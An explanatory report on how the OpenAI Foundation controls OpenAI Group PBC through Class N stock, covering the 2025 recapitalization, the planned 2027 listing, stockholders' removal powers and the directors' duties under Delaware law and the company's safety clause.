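# OpenAI's nonprofit control and its planned public listing

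## From nonprofit laboratory to a company preparing to list

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The Foundation appoints the directors of the business itself, a for-profit company called OpenAI Group PBC, and the two have the same mission: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI, OpenAI means "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI Group is now preparing to sell shares to the public and expects to be ready in 2027. People who buy shares generally want their money to grow, whereas the Foundation's directors owe their loyalty to the mission and to the public. (In legal documents the Foundation goes by the name OpenAI, Inc., or simply "the NFP", for not-for-profit.)

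### Charities, public benefit corporations and listings

A charity is a nonprofit organization with a public purpose. It may run a business and earn a surplus, but it has no owners, and nobody may take the surplus as profit. Donations must serve the purpose stated in its founding documents.

Shareholders of an ordinary company can sue directors who neglect their duties. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are the public at large (in OpenAI's case, all of humanity), who can hardly act together and mostly have no right to sue. American states fill this gap by having the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, represent the public. According to the preamble to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which restates the statute, the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that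 they comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting charitable assets. This power extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states have some authority over it.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is not a charity, despite the name. It is a for-profit company with stockholders, who may collect dividends and sell their shares at a gain. What sets it apart is a charter that names some public benefit, which the directors must weigh alongside the stockholders' money and the interests of other people the company affects. Plenty of companies have this form, among them OpenAI's rival Anthropic and the clothing maker Patagonia. Attorneys general do not supervise a PBC the way they supervise a charity. If the directors of a typical PBC disregard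 the public benefit, only the stockholders have recourse, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which comes from a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans. (Anyone who goes on to read the California memorandum should know that "public benefit corporations" in its preamble means nonprofits, the opposite of what the phrase means everywhere else in this story.)

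A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), is a company's first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. Investors who previously had to negotiate privately for shares can then buy them through a brokerage account, as can anyone else, and the share price changes by the minute. Before listing in the United States, a company must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The S-1 covers the company's business, its finances, the risks to investors and the rights of each class of share. Companies may submit a draft confidentially and revise it with the SEC's staff, but they must publish it at least 15 days before they begin formal meetings to pitch the shares to investors.

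### The laboratory and its capped-profit subsidiary

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no products or revenue. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) puts cash donations in its early years at $137 million, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, one of the founders. Cloud companies also gave computing credits and discounts.

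OpenAI's researchers concluded that the most advanced AI would need ever more computing power, and by 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion. The donations it had received were too small to cover this, so it needed investors, who would expect a return. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what anyone could earn from it.

Each investor negotiated a cap on returns in advance, set as a multiple of the investment, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Under the arrangement OpenAI announced, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where investors'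 interests and the mission might conflict. The subsidiary raised over $100 million in its first round, followed by $1 billion from Microsoft.

A second restriction was that OpenAI reserved AGI technologies for the nonprofit to govern and excluded them from Microsoft's rights to its intellectual property. Under these terms, investors would have had no share in the financial benefits of AGI (Fortune, 2024). The nonprofit could have built AGI and declined to sell it, if it judged that to be better for humanity. This was an unusual condition for a company raising billions of dollars from investors to build AGI.

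### The plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

By the end of 2024 more than 300 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI wanted far more capital than it had imagined in 2019. On 27 December 2024 its board proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would take shares in it, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The main reasons OpenAI gave were that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

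The plan's critics thought the second of these described the structure's purpose well. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich but sidelined nonprofit would give the business licence to become a "normal company". In *An Open Letter* to the two attorneys general, the Not For Private Gain campaign pointed out that, under charity law, they could supervise OpenAI's business because a charity controlled it. Once that control ended, they would keep their authority over the charity but lose nearly all of it over the company building AGI. The campaign also asked why safeguards that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had defended before Congress in 2023 had become obstacles a year later.

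OpenAI dropped the central part of the plan on 5 May 2025. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and Altman began an accompanying letter to employees by writing that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be". The company credited the change to civic leaders and to discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is believable because both officials could have gone to court to stop the restructuring.

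OpenAI would, however, replace the profit caps with ordinary stock for everyone. Altman wrote in the same letter that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but made less sense in a world with many.

### What the recapitalization removed and what it kept

The restructuring, which OpenAI calls its recapitalization, closed on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They agreed not to object, on conditions that still bind OpenAI. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. Bret Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* and wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit".

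The table below draws mostly on a comparison by Not For Private Gain of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the outcome.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full, down to management | Only the powers of a minority stockholder | Appoints the directors and can remove them; has approval rights over safety and security decisions |
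| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security issues only |
| Limit on investors' returns | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned; ordinary shares | None |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion, according to press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |

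The restructuring eliminated both the cap on profits and the reservation of AGI for the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every shareholder, including the Foundation, now owns the same type of traditional stock, which rises and falls in proportion with the company's value. If OpenAI Group builds AGI, the Foundation will have the same powers over it as over any other product. *Not For Private Gain* called the end of the AGI reservation a "poignant loss", but conceded that such a right might be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's ambition to list.

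The mission survived, word for word, as the purpose of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The Foundation also kept the power to choose the company's directors, which it holds through a special class of shares called Class N. A committee of the Foundation's board can still halt the release of a model. OpenAI Group also adopted the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The campaigners welcomed this but noted that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind it.

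The outcome is much better for the Foundation than the December 2024 plan, and even Not For Private Gain described it as a substantial improvement, but the Foundation still lost a great deal compared with the 2019 structure. OpenAI used the word "control" in its announcements both before and after the change, but the word used to mean authority over the whole business and now means choosing directors and having a say on safety. Taylor's sentence is true in the newer sense, though readers who remember the older one could easily think it claims more than it does.

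### The course of the listing plans

OpenAI would have been a very odd company to list on a stock exchange while investors' returns were capped and their deal excluded AGI. The recapitalization removed both obstacles, and Altman soon described a listing as the "most likely path", given how much capital the company needed.

On 29 January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter of that year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team* reported that the *Journal*'s unnamed sources described informal talks with Wall Street banks, and that OpenAI had hired a chief accounting officer and an executive to oversee investor relations. At the time, investors valued the company at around $500 billion. Nolan's *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (2026) added that OpenAI was reportedly racing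 to list before Anthropic.

Musk's lawsuit remained an obstacle to the listing for a few more months. He wanted a federal court to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict did not settle whether the conversion was proper, but it removed a threat that any buyer of the shares would have had to consider.

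On 8 June, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 to the SEC. It was making the filing public because it expected the news to leak, according to a statement reproduced in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI said that it had not decided when to go public, that it might be a while, and that some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company. The filing gave it the option of going public sooner. By then, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion.

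The expected date began to slip almost at once. Altman reportedly told staff that week to expect a listing within the next year (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'*, 2026). Before the end of June, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing. Dina relayed a claim that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a very large stake in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% on the news.

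On 19 August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Friar called the listing "another fundraise" and pointed out that OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, which left it free to choose when to list. In an interview on 11 September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). On 4 November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company expected to be ready in 2027, and said yes when asked whether it could list that year.

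Some of these statements are firmer than others. The January date and the June talk of delay come from unnamed sources. Altman's and Brockman's remarks are on the record, but "ready in 2027" is weaker than a promise to list that year, and OpenAI seems to be allowing for a later listing. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) describes a private funding round of about $30 billion, at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion, which would serve partly as a cushion in case the listing is late.

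As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI still planned to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Press coverage up to that date mentions no public S-1, so the most important facts about the offering are still unknown, such as what rights the new shares will carry and how OpenAI will describe the Foundation's powers to prospective investors.

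Altman defended those powers in the September interview, telling *Fortune* that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure for years because it needs to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". So far those shareholders have been the Foundation, Microsoft, employees and a limited group of investors who negotiated their entry. A listing would add many more who had no part in those negotiations and who paid a price that assumes years of growth. This raises the question of whether a charity's control can survive alongside shareholders who want returns.

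## How the Foundation controls the company through Class N stock

The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, though it owns about a quarter of the company, perhaps a little less by now. At a typical company, someone who buys 10% of the shares gets 10% of the dividends and 10% of the votes for directors, but OpenAI Group separates the financial claim from the vote.

### Control, ownership and founders' shares

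Federal securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means. The Foundation's control consists mainly of its power to choose OpenAI Group's directors and to veto a short list of actions. Its Safety and Security Committee has a separate power over model releases. The Foundation has no vote on ordinary business decisions, such as raising the price of ChatGPT or leasing a data center. If it disliked one, it would have to persuade the directors or replace them.

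Class N stock resembles the super-voting shares that founders of technology companies often keep, but the Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on how many votes it holds. Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes with a much smaller part of the stock, but that majority shrinks if he sells enough shares. OpenAI Group could issue any number of new ordinary shares and the Foundation would still appoint the whole board. The Foundation's directors must also use their power for the mission, whereas a founder is mostly free to vote in his own interest.

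*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, while an independent trust appoints a majority of the directors. Anthropic listed in November 2026. The Foundation has more control over its company's board than Anthropic's trust does, because it appoints all the directors. However, nobody at OpenAI Group appears to have a majority of the votes on general matters. When stockholders vote on something outside the Foundation's special rights, the Foundation is one large holder among several.

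### The power to appoint and the six approvals

The Foundation's rights come from Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. There may be just one Class N share. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a blog post from a firm that sets up companies, puts the number of common shares OpenAI Group may issue at 17,870,000,001. The one share above the round number is probably the Class N share.

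Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and also the power to remove them, for as long as it holds Class N stock. Paragraph 7 adds six actions that OpenAI Group may not take without the Foundation's prior written approval:

1. Amending its corporate governance guidelines.
2. Amending Article III of its certificate of incorporation, which states the mission.
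3. Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets. The term comes from venture capital and generally covers mergers and sales that hand a company to new owners.
4. Issuing more Class N stock.
5. Issuing or creating any shares that can vote on the election of directors, apart from some Class B stock.
6. Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the rights of the Class N holder.

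The Foundation's approval right over Article III also covers the safety clause in that article. OpenAI Group therefore needs the Foundation's agreement to drop the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues.

The last three approvals protect the appointment power. Without them, OpenAI Group's board could issue a second Class N share to a friendly investor or create a new class of stock with its own board seats. The sixth approval is narrower than it could be. If OpenAI Group proposed making it easier for ordinary stockholders to remove directors, the Foundation would say that this makes its appointments worth less. The company could reply that the Class N holder appoints directors as before and that the change treats all holders alike. It is unclear who would win, but the dispute is unlikely to arise while the Foundation picks the board, because Delaware law requires changes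 to the certificate to start with the directors.

Many important decisions are not on the list. OpenAI Group does not need the Foundation's approval to borrow money, to issue shares that have no vote on directors, or to license rather than sell its technology. It does not need approval for the public listing itself either. But companies almost always adopt a new certificate when they list, and it would be hard to write one for OpenAI Group without changing Article III, the classes of shares that vote on directors, or the rights of Class N. In practice, the Foundation will probably have to approve at least part of the listing in writing. In a report on the new structure's first year, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the Foundation to publish any such approval.

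The list also omits hiring and firing the chief executive. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman directly, which required only a simple majority. Today the decision belongs to OpenAI Group's board, and bylaws from October 2025 require two thirds of its nonemployee directors to agree. These details come from *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a trade newsletter's summary of an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. OpenAI Group now has nine directors, and Altman is the only employee among them. Firing him would take six votes from the other eight, so any three of them could keep him in the job.

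The Foundation could get around the bylaw by using a vote of its own board to remove company directors who support the chief executive and appoint others. This would be slower and much more public than the single vote of 2023, and the Foundation would have to be willing to remove directors from a board on which most of its own directors sit. The bylaw leaves the Foundation in control but makes it harder for the Foundation to remove the chief executive.

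### What the other shares vote on

The voting rights of Class A and Class B stock are harder to establish. OpenAI describes everyone's shares as the same type of stock. That may be accurate for financial rights, but the certificate provides for several classes of common stock and several series of preferred stock, which need not all carry the same voting rights. Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's summary of its own conditions sets out those voting rights.

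The best clue is the exception in the fifth approval. It exempts Class B from a rule about shares "entitled to vote on the election of directors", which would be unnecessary unless Class B had some vote of that kind. Yet the Foundation alone appoints directors. There are two possible explanations, and both may be true. The vote may concern removal, since Delaware's corporation statute normally gives the power to remove directors to whoever may vote in their election, and a lawyer drafting the exception could well have treated the two together. Or Class B may have no say now but would elect the board if the Foundation ever gave up Class N.

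The exception covers authorizing additional Class B shares and issuing them in an acquisition or similar transaction, but not selling them to the public for cash. If the listed shares are Class B, the Foundation therefore has to approve their issue in writing, but if they belong to a class with no vote on directors, the fifth approval does not apply. Either kind of share could be listed on an American exchange. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, listed shares with no votes in 2017.

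The exception also leaves a small gap. OpenAI Group could buy another company with Class B stock, giving the sellers whatever vote Class B has, without the Foundation's approval under that heading.

### Who owns OpenAI Group

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, less than Microsoft's 27%, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. Employees and other investors held most of the remaining 47%.

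The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since then. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new money. Not For Private Gain estimates that this reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to 22.3%, assuming all the money went into newly issued shares. In that case, the existing owners kept 730/852 of the company, or about 86%. Any shares investors bought from employees instead would not have changed the Foundation's percentage.

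The same method gives a rough estimate of how new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake. A private round of $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about the size reported in November, would reduce the stake from 22.3% to 21.8%. Selling new shares amounting to about 8% of the company would then bring it down to 20%. Stock issued to employees or used for acquisitions would reduce it further, while the Foundation's warrant could raise it again.

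None of this affects who appoints the directors. It does affect how easily other stockholders could get rid of them.

### How other stockholders can remove a director

The official summaries describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as exclusive, but not its power to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists "the sole power and authority to appoint" directors, "as well as the power to remove" them. California's memorandum uses the same construction, and the "sole right" in paragraph 19, which requires notice of changes to that right, is also the right to appoint.

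The wording was evidently deliberate, because other stockholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain, citing Article V of the certificate, reported that a two-thirds vote of the stockholders is enough, but that the other stockholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaign therefore calls the Foundation's removal power "non-exclusive". This is consistent with the official summaries but contradicts accounts that describe the Foundation's power to remove directors as "sole".

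The Foundation's ordinary shares could make two thirds harder to reach. Not For Private Gain treats them as part of the vote. If they are, each share has one vote, and the Foundation opposes the removal, then the other shareholders must supply the full two thirds. If the Foundation has a fraction *f* of the votes, the others have 1 − *f*, so the fraction of their votes needed is (2/3) / (1 − *f*).

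| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| More than 33.3% | Removal is impossible |
| 26% (October 2025) | 90% |
| 22.3% (estimate after March 2026) | 86% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 0% | 67% |

With 26% of the votes, the Foundation needed allies with a little over 7% to block the removal of a director. Microsoft alone held several times that. Without Microsoft, the other holders could not have removed a director against the Foundation's wishes, because together they had only 47%.

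The table assumes that every shareholder votes, which never happens in a listed company, where many small investors ignore the ballot. Low turnout helps the Foundation whether the two-thirds rule counts all shares in existence or only votes cast. If it counts all shares, as Delaware law usually does for removals, an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote to keep the director. With the Foundation at 22.3% and only 80% of the other shares voting, removal would fail even if all of those voting shares favored it. If the rule counts only votes cast, the Foundation's shares make up a larger part of the total, and the portion of the other votes needed for removal rises from 86% to about 91%.

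The least certain part of the arithmetic is its assumption that all classes of stock vote on removal. If only some classes can vote, the result depends on the Foundation's share of those classes, which could be higher or lower than 26%. A listing could also change that share, depending on which class the public buys.

### Whether OpenAI Group would be a "controlled company"

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq call a listed company a controlled company if one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. They exempt controlled companies from the requirements to have a majority of independent directors and independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. A controlled company still needs an independent audit committee and must tell investors which exemptions it uses.

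The test is based on voting power in director elections, not stock ownership. OpenAI Group would almost certainly pass it, since the Foundation appoints all the directors. The doubt about Class B hardly affects this result. If Class B holders can only vote to remove directors, or can only elect them once Class N is gone, the Foundation still has all the voting power that counts toward the test.

Controlled-company status would not give OpenAI Group much freedom, however. The California memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on its board, along with audit, compensation and nominating committees made up solely of independent directors. These are the main requirements the exchanges would waive. The exemption would still let OpenAI Group avoid the exchanges' definition of independence, and the memorandum leaves that judgment largely to the company's board. Investors can check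 the registration statement for whether the company intends to use the exemption. If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, OpenAI Group would no longer be a controlled company and would have to phase in the normal rules, typically within a year.

### A takeover bid at a high premium

In February 2025 Musk made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI, which its board rejected. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes the offer as a turning point in Musk's feud with Altman. Days later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly in part to guard against an unwelcome bid. Not For Private Gain drew attention to that report because it suggests a less noble origin for rights like those of Class N. Companies often use such rights to entrench their founders.

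If a similar bid came after the listing, at twice the market price, most public stockholders would want to accept. But if the bidder proposed a merger, OpenAI Group's board would have to agree and the Foundation would have to approve in writing, so the Foundation could block it.

The bidder could also bypass the board and offer to buy shares directly from stockholders. If everyone except the Foundation sold, the bidder would own almost 78% of the company. In most companies, it would then replace the board within months. At OpenAI Group, it could remove three of the nine directors in the first year, but the Foundation would appoint their replacements. The same thing would happen the next year. A sensible bidder would foresee paying an enormous premium for most of OpenAI's profits and no seats on the board.

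Class N makes a hostile takeover close to impossible, because any serious bidder would have to persuade the Foundation. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell control must generally get the best price they can. The Foundation's directors have to ask what serves the mission, and may turn down any amount. But a bid at twice the market price would also double the value of the Foundation's stake, and a board that wanted to sell could easily justify it by the good a charity could do with the money. The Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before consenting to a change of control.

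### A campaign to remove safety-minded directors

Suppose three directors persuade OpenAI Group's board to hold back a profitable model for six months, the shares fall by a third, and a hedge fund starts a campaign to remove all three. Stockholders could remove at most three directors from a board of nine in one year. If the Foundation votes its 22.3% stake against removal, the fund needs 86% of all the other votes, and campaigns of this kind struggle to win half.

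Even if stockholders succeed in removing three directors, the Foundation chooses the replacements, who may be just as cautious. Nothing in the California memorandum prevents it from appointing the same three people again, and stockholders cannot fill the seats themselves. Not For Private Gain pointed out that if stockholders were not limited to removing one third of the directors a year, they could in theory cancel the Foundation's appointments by removing every new director they disliked as soon as that director was appointed.

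Removal by stockholders is a poor legal route to a less cautious board, but the campaign still objected to stockholders having any such power, and its objection has some merit. A removal vote can put pressure on a director even if it fails. A director with a reputation to protect may want to avoid a public fight, particularly one that half of the other stockholders support, and such a fight makes it harder to recruit the next cautious director. But investors can also weaken directors' resolve and threaten their reputations in other ways.

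It would be more troubling if the Foundation's own board, rather than the hedge fund, wanted the three directors gone. The board can dismiss them by its own vote, and neither the two-thirds requirement nor the one-third limit applies. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company. Not For Private Gain argued that if people on both boards end up loyal mainly to the business, the power to hire and fire directors becomes "effectively meaningless" as a form of charitable control. It would then mainly strengthen those same people against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

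The events of November 2023 show that legal control may not be enough even for a board that wants to use it. The nonprofit's directors had undisputed authority to fire Altman. Within days, Stokel-Walker recounts, a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors had brought him back, and most of the directors responsible were on their way out. The directors were not outvoted, and having Class N stock then would not have helped them, because they already had all the formal power it confers.

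### A Foundation that sells all its common stock

The Foundation's ordinary shares were worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes *The New York Times*. A charity with nearly all its wealth in one company might reasonably want to sell some of it, and after a listing it could find buyers far more easily. This raises the question of what would happen if the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares.

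The Foundation could sell its entire equity stake and keep control of the company, including the power to appoint the whole board, because Class N is separate from its ordinary stock. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) makes this point as a warning to investors. The memorandum supports it, since every right in paragraphs 2 and 7 depends only on holding Class N.

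The Foundation would lose its votes as an ordinary stockholder, including those on matters such as executives' pay. The other stockholders could then remove a director with two thirds of their votes, down from 86%. That would still be difficult, but a determined campaign after a disaster might succeed.

It is unclear whether this arrangement would be good for the mission. At present the Foundation loses billions on paper whenever a safety decision hurts OpenAI's share price. Without shares, it could delay a model without losing money, which is roughly what one would want from a guardian of safety. But investors would then be supplying all the money to a company whose board answered to an organization with no financial stake, and they would pay less for the shares or demand that the Foundation's rights expire. The Foundation's stake therefore makes its control easier for other owners to accept,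 because it gains and loses along with them.

### Whether the Foundation may give up Class N

The attorneys general made the Foundation's control a condition of the recapitalization, but the Foundation may give up that control. Paragraph 2 of the memorandum leaves the decision whether to relinquish the Class N stock, "if ever", to the Foundation's board.

If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock, it would lose its power to appoint directors and all six of its approval rights. The safety clause would remain in the certificate, but OpenAI Group's directors and stockholders could amend it without the Foundation's approval. The Safety and Security Committee's approval right comes from a separate contract and might survive for a time, but a board that the Foundation no longer appointed would have little reason to renew or respect it.

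The Foundation's directors could not give up control without good reason. They have a duty to support the mission, and a transaction that took away the Foundation's rights would normally require notice to the attorney general. But their duty does not require them to keep control. They could argue that the Foundation would do more good with, say, another $100 billion for medical research than with the right to appoint a technology company's board. OpenAI's board made a very similar proposal in December 2024 and dropped it only after the attorneys general became involved.

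OpenAI promised in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and Altman defended the arrangement in September 2026. Both statements are good evidence of what the company intends, but neither stockholders nor members of the public could enforce them, and OpenAI made the 2025 promise more than a year before it filed for a listing.

Not For Private Gain evidently wanted a firmer assurance, and in September 2026 it asked OpenAI to confirm, in its first annual report on the mission, that the Foundation's powers would survive both the listing and any later rearrangement of the share classes. It also found that OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate since the restructuring. This is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence of what will happen at the listing, because a company's new certificate usually takes effect only when the offering closes.

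The public registration statement should include that certificate or a detailed description of it. This would show what votes the new shares carry and whether Class N has a sunset clause, a provision that ends special voting rights after a fixed period or when the holder's stake falls below some level. Groups of large investors have asked for such clauses for years, often with a seven-year limit, and many companies with super-voting shares have agreed to them. A sunset clause on Class N would let OpenAI list with the Foundation fully in control and still give investors a date on which that control ends. OpenAI Group could not adopt one without the Foundation's written approval, because it would harm the rights of the Class N holder.

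## What directors may weigh when safety and profit conflict

The Foundation can choose OpenAI Group's directors, but it cannot give them orders. The directors' duties come from Delaware law and the company's certificate of incorporation, and would be the same if investors had appointed them. They must balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests on most questions, but may not consider those interests at all on safety and security issues.

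### Three standards applied to one decision

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximize its long-term value for stockholders. According to the case law summarized in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), they may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. In practice the duty is looser, because a cautious board can usually argue that accidents are bad for business. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) adds that managers can get away with giving up profit for the public's sake if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. They could not do so openly and on a large scale.

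Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*) requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The section does not specify how much weight to give each.

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors normally have to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Article III of the certificate makes an exception for safety and security issues. On these, the board, having "considered the appropriate balance" of the three factors, "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial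 interests "or any other interest". This is stricter than OpenAI's statement before the recapitalization that the mission would always guide safety decisions.

Suppose OpenAI Group has a model ready for release, and three more months of testing would cost it $2 billion in profit. The testing would remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $50 billion. On average, testing saves the company $0.5 billion and the public as a whole $5 billion.

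| | Ordinary Delaware company | Public benefit corporation | OpenAI Group under the safety clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must pursue | Long-term value for stockholders | A balance of stockholders, affected people and the public benefit | The mission only |
| Putting the mission ahead of profit | Allowed only if it pays in the long run | Allowed | Required |
| Putting profit ahead of the mission | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
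| The model in the example | Release, since testing costs $2 billion and saves $0.5 billion | Either choice is lawful | Test, unless the delay would itself harm humanity |

### What balancing permits

Balancing lets directors rank the mission first but does not require them to. Fried and Reiter point out that a board could give profit a third of the weight, or only 20%, with 40% for each of the other two interests. They were writing about the risks to investors, but a board that gave profit 80% of the weight would be just as hard to challenge.

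Section 365(b), which lawyers call a safe harbor, treats directors as having fulfilled their duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any decision that a sensible person could defend passes this test.

Delaware's Court of Chancery issued its first written ruling on the duties of PBC directors in *Drakes Landing*, on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that was short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that directors who hand over control must get the best price available. The court held that this rule does not apply to a PBC, because a duty to pursue price alone is inconsistent with a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. It then dismissed the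 case under the safe harbor. The stockholders had challenged only the search for a better price, not how the directors balanced the other interests. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that informed, disinterested PBC directors should have "significant protection and flexibility".

This flexibility worried critics of OpenAI's restructuring. In a letter to the two attorneys general in May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that the nonprofit's power to appoint directors would not by itself protect the mission, because its appointees might conclude that balancing required them to choose profit. If the nonprofit fired them, their replacements would have the same duty and might reach the same conclusion.

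The argument about replacing directors is not very convincing. Given the safe harbor, a court would rarely find that directors had given the mission too much weight, so a determined nonprofit could appoint directors who would use their discretion in the mission's favor. But a nonprofit that had lost interest in the mission could just as lawfully appoint directors who would do the opposite. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) therefore argued in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the company's certificate had to explicitly put the mission first. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on PBCs, had also signed the letter.

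They wanted to preserve a rule OpenAI already had. Under the operating agreement of the old capped-profit company, the duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" on every subject. The attorneys general obtained this priority only for safety and security. For everything else, OpenAI describes its public benefit corporation structure as a way to ensure that "mission and commercial success advance together". That is a reasonable hope, but it does not help a director when the two conflict.

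### What it means to consider only the mission

After a listing, a cautious director might worry about being sued. If the board delays a model and the shares fall by a third, some stockholders will probably sue. The safety clause would be a strong defense, because it provides that directors who comply with it also meet their fiduciary duties and are not liable for doing so. The directors would probably win even without the clause, because the safe harbor already covers them and another article of the certificate spares directors without a conflict of interest from paying damages for a failure to balance.

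The clause therefore adds only a little protection for cautious directors and matters more for directors who want to release the model. Under the clause, those directors may not justify the release by deciding that $2 billion in profit is worth the risk, as they lawfully could under balancing. A director could still be swayed by the share price and give a different reason in the minutes.

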